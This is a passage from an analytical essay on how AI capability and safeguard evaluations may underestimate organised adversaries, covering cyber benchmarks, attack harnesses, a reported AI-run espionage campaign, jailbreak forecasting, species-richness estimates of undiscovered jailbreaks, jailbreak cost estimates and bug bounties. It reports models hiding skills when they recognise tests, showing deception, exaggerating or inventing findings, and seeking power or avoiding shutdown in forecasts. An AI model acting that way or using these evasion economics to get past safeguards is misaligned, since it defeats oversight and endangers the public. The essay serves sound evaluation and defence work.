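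These results date from 2024 and earlier, and the models are obsolete. But in each case, a single team later more than doubled the original score by changing the software around the model and continuing to work on it.

The consulting firm Booz Allen found a similar effect in *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), which scores 18 models on how well they find software flaws and break into a defended company network. To measure the models alone, the firm gave each one a computer to attack from but no supporting software. Claude Mythos came first with 80 points, and Claude Sonnet 5 came 15th with 13.

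Booz Allen then paired Sonnet with an *attack harness*, software that connects a model to tools, memory and feedback, and reports that the combination rivalled Mythos. Constantin (2026) observed in *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* that cheap software had invalidated the firm's own ranking. Booz Allen concludes that evaluating models in isolation "materially understates the risk".

Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it benefits when clients worry about AI hackers, but some of its other results are less alarming. Many kinds of model scored close to the maximum on a test with a planted flaw. On a real flaw in a large software library, nine leading models scored zero. Only Anthropic's most advanced models identified it, and only Mythos 5 could exploit it. A harness can keep a model organised during a long break-in, but it may not help much if the model doesn't recognise the flaw.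 An evaluator who used only the planted flaw would have overestimated most of these models.

Extra time sometimes adds little. Anthropic's *Claude is competitive with humans in (some) cyber competitions* (2025) describes seven contests the company entered in the first half of 2025. In one, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges within an hour, but only two more over the next two days. In two of the hardest contests, it solved no challenges.

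In an easier contest for school pupils, Claude progressed slowest when a researcher typed the challenges into a chat window, and much faster when it had a standard collection of hacking software. These models predate the change that AISI saw in November 2025, so newer ones would probably make better use of two days.

### Palisade's open contests

Palisade also tried letting other people do the elicitation. In March 2025, it and the training platform Hack The Box held a 48-hour contest, AI vs. Humans, with 20 hacking challenges and a $7,500 prize pool. AI agents working without human help competed against experienced human teams. Of 403 teams that registered, 158 solved at least one challenge. The organisers had tested one of their own agents, React&Plan, on older challenges and aimed for a difficulty at which it would solve about half.

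The following week, AI teams could also enter Cyber Apocalypse, a harder contest with more than 8,000 human teams.

| Agent | Entered by | AI vs. Humans (20 challenges) | Cyber Apocalypse (62 challenges) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Security startup | 19 | 20 |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 19 | 5 |
| FCT | Frontier AI company | 19 | Did not enter |
| Imperturbable | Individual | 19 | Did not enter |
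| Cyagent | Researchers | 18 | Did not enter |
| Project S1ngularity | Individual | 14 | Did not enter |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 14 | 2 |
| Aider | Palisade | Did not enter | 3 |

Four of the seven agents in the first contest solved 19 challenges, almost twice what the organisers had expected of React&Plan. Petrov and Volkov credit crowdsourcing, but their results suggest a narrower conclusion.

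React&Plan solved 14 challenges instead of the expected ten. So of the nine extra challenges that the best agents solved, four could be due to luck or to the organisers misjudging the difficulty. (If React&Plan had an independent 50% chance on each challenge, it would solve 14 or more about 6% of the time.) One of the agents that solved 19 was Palisade's own, an off-the-shelf copy of Claude Code with instructions for this type of contest. Palisade could therefore have got the top score without outsiders, although it might not have thought to question its first estimate without the contest.

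Pooling the agents' results would not have helped either. According to Anthropic, every AI team failed the same challenge, so the seven agents together solved 19, the same number as each of the best four solved alone. The outsiders apparently included Anthropic itself. It says Claude finished 30th with 19 challenges solved, which matches the entry called FCT. The researcher in charge started Claude 32 minutes late because he was moving into a new apartment, and he went back to moving while it worked.

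CAI's developers spent about 500 hours on their agent, and Imperturbable's spent 17. Both agents solved 19 of the contest's 20 challenges, but with so few challenges, the contest could not show much of a difference between good agents.

Agents were further from solving every challenge in Cyber Apocalypse. CAI solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and Palisade's best agent solved five. Most of this gap may be because about two-thirds of the challenges required an agent to interact with other machines, which Palisade had not designed its software to do. That left about 21 challenges within its reach. The two developers may also have used different models.

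An evaluator using only Palisade's software would have reported that AI could solve 8% of the challenges, when another agent could solve 32%. A missing feature can therefore make an evaluation underestimate capability by a factor of four. Palisade and CAI's developers were the only AI teams in Cyber Apocalypse, so the result compares two developers rather than a crowd and an individual. The four agents together solved at most 30 different challenges, 20 of which CAI solved.

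An open contest can still help, because an organiser may not know which outsider has the best software, but that outsider may not enter. Palisade invited nine startups that build AI hacking tools, and none accepted. Another startup, which develops CAI, volunteered. Companies with strong attacking agents may have little reason to demonstrate them for a share of $7,500, and a criminal group has even less. The winning score is therefore another lower bound on capability.

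### What evaluators can do that attackers cannot

Developers can turn off a model's safeguards for an evaluator. In August 2026, AISI described switching off cyber classifiers as common practice in frontier evaluations, because it helps measure a model's maximum capability. An attacker who uses a commercial model has to get past those safeguards first.

AISI relied on this advantage in its hardest hacking test so far. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a simulated company network with strong security and no planted way in. The agents started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login for it, and they had to gain administrator control of the research department's systems.

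| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). The institute tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before its release. Four days can therefore be enough for a demanding test if the evaluators have prepared it in advance.

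The results depended on the token budget. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 73.1 million tokens per run for GPT-6.2 Astra. All 12 runs succeeded, so at least six of the successes took that many tokens or more. Those six would have failed under a cap of 50 million, the large budget in AISI's earlier study.

Several conditions made the network easier to attack than AISI intended or than a real one might be. The computers ran automated protection, but no person or AI system was there to respond to an attack. One Windows security feature was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked recent security updates. A mistake in the network's settings also let the agents reach protected systems without first breaking into the outer ones. Unlike most organisations' networks, this one was small and had no real users or cloud services.

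AISI notes that the models could have done better with better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human guide. It also did not measure how much they could help a human attacker. The same test could therefore underestimate the models' skill while overestimating how easily they would break into a real company.

In April, AISI had made a similar point about its practice networks, which had no active defenders and did not penalise agents for actions that would set off alarms. In a trial by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, a defending agent shut out a team of attackers within 48 minutes, which suggests that active defenders could make a large difference.

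A simple model shows how errors in both directions combine. Suppose that an adversary gets past a model's safeguards with probability s. If so, the model is capable of a certain attack with probability c, and the target's defenders fail to stop it with probability d. The adversary's chance of success is

s × c × d

An evaluator who turns off the safeguards and leaves out the defenders sets s and d to 1 and measures only c. Suppose the evaluator finds that c is 0.3, but an adversary with better tools could raise it to 0.6. If s and d are both 0.5 in reality, the adversary's chance of success is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15. The evaluator has underestimated the model's capability by half, yet 0.3 is still twice the adversary's chance of success.

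Organised adversaries can also attack many targets, but the same safeguards protect the model in every attack, so an adversary who can't get past them fails everywhere. If an adversary has a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards, and then an independent 30% chance of success at each of ten targets, the chance of at least one success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.7^10), or about 49%. It would be about 80% if each attack had a fully independent 15% chance of success. Adding more targets can't raise the chance above 50%. With many targets, success therefore depends mainly on the strength of the safeguards, which a test with the safeguards off can't measure.

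### Two organised campaigns

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case of an organised adversary using coordinated agents. In September 2025, the company detected what it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including large technology companies and government agencies. It confirmed a handful of break-ins. Over ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts it found, alerted victims and worked with the authorities.

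People chose the targets and approved the most important steps, while groups of Claude agents did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. In one example, the agents worked for one to four hours and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results. The agents kept detailed records so that different operators could take over, and the attackers seem to have passed their access to other teams for longer-term spying.

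Most of the group's hacking tools were ordinary open-source programs, and its own development work went mainly into connecting them to Claude. This fits the evidence from Booz Allen and Palisade that the software around a model greatly affects what it can do. An evaluator who tested Claude only in a chat window would have missed much of what the group could do, but one with good supporting software might have matched the group.

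Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its results. More agents can produce more false claims as well as more break-ins. Evaluators can check results more easily than the operators could, because a practice network can confirm a success automatically.

Failure on very hard tests is poor evidence that a model is harmless in the hands of an organised group. In August, the month before it detected the campaign, Anthropic published the results of its seven contests, including two in which Claude solved nothing. Those failures are compatible with real break-ins, because the hardest contests consist of problems that challenge the best human experts, while a group that tries 30 organisations needs only a few with weak security.

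Anthropic's account has no independent confirmation, and the company could see only how the group used Claude. Nobody knows what the same people would have achieved without AI, or with a single agent.

The other campaign involved *distillation*, or training one model on the outputs of another. In September 2026, a joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on an industrial scale. It alleges that the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that they spread these requests across many services to avoid detection. Just Security reports that one network in an earlier case ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once.

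China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*, the ministry argued that distillation is a common and neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry also threatened to retaliate if the United States took action against Chinese companies. The American agencies agree that distillation can be legitimate, but they object to its scale, how the companies got access and the use of restricted features.

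If the accusations are accurate, they show how long an organisation can keep questioning a model, but not that it found hidden behaviour. Ordinary answers are useful for training, so most of the requests may have revealed nothing that other users don't see. The number of tokens is also not far beyond what evaluators use. AISI's 12 runs with GPT-6.2 Astra would total almost 900 million tokens if each used the median amount, though an agent's total usually includes rereading its own earlier work. Evaluators are less likely to be able to make millions of separate, varied requests, or to have almost two years to make them.

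Capability evaluations test what people can do with a particular model. They do not also measure how well an organisation could use distillation, which involves collecting enough of the model's answers to train another model with some of the same skills, possibly without the same safeguards.

### Capability, safeguards and hidden objectives

Capability evaluations probably underestimate organised adversaries when the evaluators use small budgets or little supporting software. Most of the measured shortfall comes from effort and tools rather than the number of people, so one well-funded team can remove much of it. No published study compares an evaluator's results with what a real organised adversary got from the same model, so the size of the remaining shortfall is unknown.

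Underestimation is harder to measure when models reach the maximum score. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that evaluations meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months". GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, which shows that it can reliably defeat that network, but not how much harder a network would have to be to stop it. Such a result may show enough danger to decide on safeguards, even if it understates the model's skill.

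Evaluations seem more likely to underestimate organised adversaries when they measure safeguard strength, though the size of the underestimate is even less certain. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the refusal, ten attempts would get past it at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, and an answer that isn't a refusal may still be useless. But a refusal rate on a fixed set of attacks doesn't measure how well the model would hold up against a group that keeps developing new ones. Experts broke one of Anthropic's systems after a large bounty crowd had not, which is a reason for caution.

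Developers correct for some of the ways evaluations can underestimate organised adversaries. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds and uses automated attackers to look for new ones. It also sets stricter limits on accounts it considers high-risk and monitors some users across conversations. A real adversary who tries thousands of attacks may therefore attract attention, while an authorised tester can keep going. Anthropic says an espionage group's sustained activity eventually led to its detection, but by then the group had broken into several organisations. Tests that measure only whether an attack gets through leave out the protection that monitoring provides, though monitoring may detect an attack too late to prevent harm.

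The argument is weakest for hidden objectives, because a developer's own auditors usually have better access than outsiders to the model's weights and training data. In Anthropic's auditing game, the three teams with that access succeeded, while the team without it failed after more than 70 person-hours. An organised group of outsiders could spend far longer, but nobody has shown that it would find an objective a well-equipped auditor had missed.

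Evaluations can miss hidden objectives if a model behaves differently during a test. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models are cheating more and learning to tell when they are being evaluated. Such a model could mislead additional evaluators in the same way if they ran similar tests. Some worrying behaviour does appear unprompted. AISI reported in August that models had shown signs of autonomy and deception during its cyber tests, which gave them internet access, although nobody had specifically prompted them to. But if a model recognises a test and hides a skill, the evaluation will underestimate what any user could get from it, including someone working alone.

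## How can testers allow for attackers they cannot assemble?

Evaluators can't recruit an intelligence service to test a model, or wait two years to see what it finds. But they can use the results they have to forecast the outcome of a larger search, estimate how many jailbreaks remain undiscovered, or work out what an attack would cost. They can also keep paying outsiders to look for jailbreaks after the model's release. Each approach depends on an assumption about attackers that may be wrong.

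### Forecasting from a small sample

A developer might test a model on a few thousand queries before release, and the public might then send it billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict whether so many more queries would bring out behaviour that had not appeared in the test.

Their method relies on variation in a model's answers. A query that nearly always gets a refusal may still get a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries. The team calls this chance the query's *elicitation probability*. Testers can estimate it by sampling many answers to the same query. Calculating how likely the model is to produce one particular harmful sentence takes less computation, but it requires access to the model's output probabilities, which outsiders often lack.

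The forecast has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of queries, for example 1,000 attempts to get instructions for making a certain poison.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability, p, of each query.
3. Take the ten queries with the highest p, because a few unusually effective queries often account for much of the risk.
4. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and plot the scores against the logarithm of their rarity. (The top query of 1,000 counts as one in 1,000, the second as one in 500, and so on.)
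5. Fit a straight line and extend it to the number of queries expected after release.

On this line, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest p by the same fraction. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best of 100 queries has a p of 10^−6 and the best of 1,000 has a p of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so the forecast shrinks it by another third for each further factor of ten:

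| Queries | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% (measured) |
| 1,000 | 0.01% (measured) |
| 10,000 | 0.2% (forecast) |
| 100,000 | 1.7% (forecast) |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% (forecast) |

A tester who sent each of the 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see no harmful answers and might conclude that the model was safe.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, a branch of statistics. In large samples from many kinds of data, the highest values follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel distribution.

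They tested the method on 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 computer-written queries about each. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the more dangerous error because it gives developers false confidence. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of just the top ten, gave forecasts that were too low 72% of the time.

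The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within a factor of ten, the rest must have been off by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which leaves out every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team sampled whole answers and checked them for a telling keyword. The forecast errors were much smaller, and the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the highest p would exceed 50%.

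Jones and colleagues also forecast how often models would choose to seek power, avoid being shut down or copy themselves elsewhere, depending on the standing instructions a business had given them. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by five percentage points on average. But the models answered multiple-choice questions, and they may behave differently in real work.

The method's main assumption is that later queries will resemble the test queries. Real attackers adapt, but the team studied only attackers who don't. Adaptive attacks did far better than fixed templates in Franco's tests of Fable 5, so a forecast based on the templates could have been far too low. A forecast from a sample of bounty hunters' attempts therefore estimates the pooled findings of a much bigger crowd of similar people. It can't predict what they would find if they shared their work, or what a specialist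 with better tools would find.

Developers can partly correct for this by sampling from the strongest attacker they have, and the forecasts can help them choose it. In 223 simulated choices between a cheap attacking model and an expensive one with fewer queries, following the forecasts led to the better option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always making the same choice. When the two options differed by a factor of more than 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

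### Estimating what remains unfound

Ecologists have a similar problem when they catch some of the insects in a forest and want to know how many species they missed. Nearly all the information comes from the rare species they caught, as *Estimating and comparing microbial diversity in the presence of sequencing errors* explains. Common species help little, because any reasonable sample will include them.

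Suppose that a bounty receives 200 reports of successful jailbreaks, and the organisers sort them into 60 kinds. Of these, 24 kinds appear once, 12 appear twice and the other 24 appear more often. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

The *Good–Turing* estimate, which I. J. Good and Alan Turing developed while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, gives the chance that the next report will be of a new kind. It is the number of kinds seen once divided by the number of reports:

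24 / 200 = 12%

To see why, we can remove one of the 200 reports at random. There is a 12% chance that it was the only one of its kind and so would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 199. The next 200 reports should therefore reveal at most about 24 new kinds, and probably fewer, because the chance of finding a new kind falls as people find more of them.

The *Chao1* estimate gives a minimum for the total number of kinds. Schmitz and Rahmann (2025), in *A comprehensive review and evaluation of species richness estimation*, show how to derive it. If every kind is equally likely to turn up, and each appears λ times on average, the number seen twice divided by the number seen once should be about λ/2. Here that ratio is 12/24, so λ is 1. The number seen once divided by the number never seen should be about λ, so about 24 kinds are missing. In general:

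kinds found + (kinds seen once)² / (2 × kinds seen twice) = 60 + 24² / (2 × 12) = 84

Because some jailbreaks are harder to find than others, Chao1 gives a lower bound on the number of missing kinds, though chance can push the estimate too high in a particular sample. When Schmitz and Rahmann tested such methods on simulated data, they were often accurate as lower bounds but tended to underestimate the total in small samples from varied populations. *Saved in translation?*, which applies Chao1 to lost medieval texts, takes the view that a reliable minimum is better than an inaccurate best guess.

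Both estimates assume that the reports are random, independent draws. Copying between testers breaks this assumption, and so does careless sorting:

| What happens | Reports | Kinds | Seen once | Seen twice | Chance next report is new | Minimum number of kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testers work separately | 200 | 60 | 24 | 12 | 12% | 84 |
| Testers copy 12 of the rare finds, once each | 212 | 60 | 12 | 24 | 5.7% | 63 |
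| Testers copy all 24 rare finds, once each | 224 | 60 | 0 | 36 | 0% | 60 |
| Organisers mistake 12 reworded common jailbreaks for new kinds | 200 | 72 | 36 | 12 | 18% | 126 |

In the third row, 24 copied reports make the search look complete, although they revealed nothing new about the model. They remove at least 24 undiscovered kinds from the estimate. Sorting errors have the opposite effect, and 12 of them raise the minimum from 84 to 126. These errors are easy to make with jailbreaks because there is no agreed rule for when two jailbreaks are the same kind.

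Organisers therefore face a trade-off, because banning sharing makes the estimates more trustworthy but prevents cooperation that might uncover more hidden behaviour. They could get some of both benefits by having testers work separately at first, then calculating the estimates before opening a shared log. It would also help to ask testers where each idea came from and to count only independent discoveries.

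Some dependence may be tolerable in a very large sample. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied these estimates to *fuzzing*, in which software sends a program huge numbers of generated inputs to expose bugs. The fuzzer built new inputs from earlier ones that had produced something interesting, so its inputs were not independent. Over a total of 8.2 months of fuzzing on six programs, the estimates still performed reasonably well and became more accurate as the number of inputs grew. The same improvement is not guaranteed for a bounty with a few hundred successful reports.

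The Good–Turing estimate can also help organisers decide who should search next. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) describes a method that estimates each searcher's chance of finding something new. A red team could estimate this chance for each of its attacking programs and give more computing time to the one with the highest, even if another had found more so far.

None of this covers jailbreaks the testers had no chance of finding, such as a method that takes a specialist team six months to develop. The 84 kinds are a minimum for what people like these testers could find by working the same way.

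### Putting a price on an attack

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. The team, mainly from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, tested four leading models in July 2026. It collected 67 basic jailbreak techniques, which can be combined in more than 100 million ways. It then tried 1,000 random combinations and another 500 that one experienced red-teamer had chosen.

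The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. To save money, the team first tried each combination on eight requests per area and dropped it from any area where it worked on fewer than half. The team then tested the remaining combinations on 24 more requests, and after that on the full set of 72. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the full set in at least one area.

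| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert choices | Average cost per random find |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 (6.3%) | 385 (77%) | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 (1.8%) | 231 (46%) | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000, if one exists |

The last column gives the average cost per jailbreak found. The team also calculated the cost for an attacker who needs only one jailbreak but must confirm that it works reliably. Depending on the area, this was $102 to $206 for Grok 4.5 and $307 to $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These ranges exclude biology, because random search found no universal jailbreak there for any of the four models.

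The $14,000 figure comes from a search that found no universal jailbreaks. If a random combination had a 0.3% chance of being a universal jailbreak, 1,000 combinations would all fail only about 5% of the time (0.997^1,000 ≈ 0.05). We can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 0.3%, which means an attacker would have to try more than 330 combinations on average. Timm and colleagues reasoned this way to estimate a minimum cost of about $14,200.

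They give the same minimum for biology on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so the figure mainly reflects how far the team searched. It doesn't show that Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are equally secure, or that either could be broken for $15,000. A bigger search that also found nothing would have produced a higher minimum.

The estimate covers the fees for querying the models, but not the wages of the people who built the toolkit and wrote the test requests. It also leaves out the work of the people who invented the many techniques taken from published research and online forums. An attacker without such a toolkit would have to build or buy one. Timm and colleagues therefore treat the figures as a way to compare models, not as real prices. The ranking stayed the same under every setting they tried for the calculation.

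The figure is an average, so it also leaves out luck. An attacker who would need $14,200 on average has about a 10% chance of succeeding within the first $1,420. If a hundred people each spent $142 on different random combinations, at least one of them would succeed about 63% of the time. A high average cost therefore protects less than it seems to against many small attackers, even if they never communicate.

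Expertise can greatly reduce the effort an attack takes. The red-teamer's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal against Grok 4.5, and about 26 times as likely against Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though the red-teamer had not tailored them to any model. However, the red-teamer did best on nearly the same models and areas as random search did. Random search was therefore a good way to find where these two models were weak, but it did not reliably show how weak they would be against a skilled person.

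An organised adversary could also use methods that the team deliberately left out, especially adaptive attacks, some of which worked on Fable 5 in Franco's tests. The cost estimate assumes that attackers search roughly as the toolkit does, but a well-funded group probably wouldn't.

The automated judges add some error. People checked 600 answers and found that the judges had missed 24% of the real jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Nobody checked whether the harmful instructions were accurate.

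FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), points out that an attacker who fails with one model will probably try others. The high cost of jailbreaking Fable 5 does little to protect the public if a model that costs $58 to break can give the same help. Developers who test only their own models will overlook an attacker's option to switch models.

### Paying people to keep looking

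Forecasts and cost estimates describe a model at one moment, but attackers keep improving their methods while the model is available. A bounty that stays open lets outsiders try those new methods too.

OpenAI has run bounties for universal jailbreaks in biology since July 2025, when *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent. The early rounds covered one model each. *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt to get answers to all ten questions about biology and chemistry. The first team to get all ten answers with several prompts could win $10,000. Heise's *OpenAI launches bug bounty program for biosafety* reported that the 2026 round for GPT-5.5 had five questions, the same top prize and a testing period from 28 April to 27 July.

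On 9 July 2026, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) announced that the programme would become permanent and private, starting with GPT-5.6. The company doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 and said it might pay smaller amounts for partial success. People can apply at any time, but they must sign a non-disclosure agreement. The programme stopped covering GPT-5.5 after 27 July, although attackers can keep working on an older model for as long as it remains available.

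The approach depends on the right people taking part and reporting what they find, and the money alone may not attract them. Anthropic's public test produced one clear universal jailbreak in about 3,700 hours of serious effort. At that rate, a $50,000 reward would average about $13.50 an hour, and most people would get nothing. OpenAI's safeguards may be easier or harder to break, but the reward probably appeals most to people who think they are much better than average or who enjoy the work.

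A selection process may also exclude useful people. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) sought researchers with experience in red teaming, security, or chemical and biological risk. That is sensible for such a dangerous subject, but it could turn away a talented hobbyist with no track record. The company's public scheme, *Safety Bug Bounty*, excludes jailbreaks and directs people to the private programmes. People who are invited may also decline, as nine startups did when Palisade asked them to join its contest.

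The $10,000 team prize in the GPT-5 round was a useful idea, because an organised adversary could also combine several partial jailbreaks. The published rewards for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 no longer include a specific prize for combining them, though OpenAI could still pay for this as a partial success.

### Secrecy and shared learning

In the GPT-5.5 round, the confidentiality rules covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026).

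There are good reasons to keep a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret. Anyone who reads it can use it, and a patch may not stop reworded versions. Publication could also expose other companies' models to attack. In the 2025 prompt injection contest, attacks that broke the most robust model often worked on the others too. If jailbreaks carry over in the same way, a method that defeats OpenAI's safeguards may well defeat weaker ones.

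But this is also a reason to tell other developers. A tester who has signed the agreement needs OpenAI's permission to warn them, so those developers depend on OpenAI to pass the information on. A criminal group that finds the same method can share it with anyone.

Secrecy may also reduce the number of people who take part. A confidential programme offers none of the public attention that many of Inie and colleagues' interviewees enjoyed, and its members add nothing to the shared knowledge that later testers will start from.

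Partial disclosure can avoid some of these drawbacks. Timm and colleagues removed operational details from their public report and gave the affected companies the full version before publication. Government bodies, safety institutes, other leading developers and established security researchers can request the full version. Dziemian and colleagues did something similar with their contest data. A finding shared this way reaches most of the people who can act on it, though researchers without an established reputation may still be refused.

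Companies could also publish much more about their bounties without revealing any jailbreak method. Useful figures would include the number of testers, their hours and attempts, and how many kinds of jailbreak they found once, twice or more often. Anthropic released several of these figures for its invited test, so outsiders can judge how little the lack of universal jailbreaks proved. If a company says only that nobody has won the prize, the public can't tell how many people tried, how expert they were or how long they spent.

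A permanent private programme could let its testers cooperate. They have all signed the same agreement, so OpenAI could give some of them a shared log and ask others to work separately, without making any jailbreak public. It would also have to replace the single prize with rewards that don't discourage sharing.
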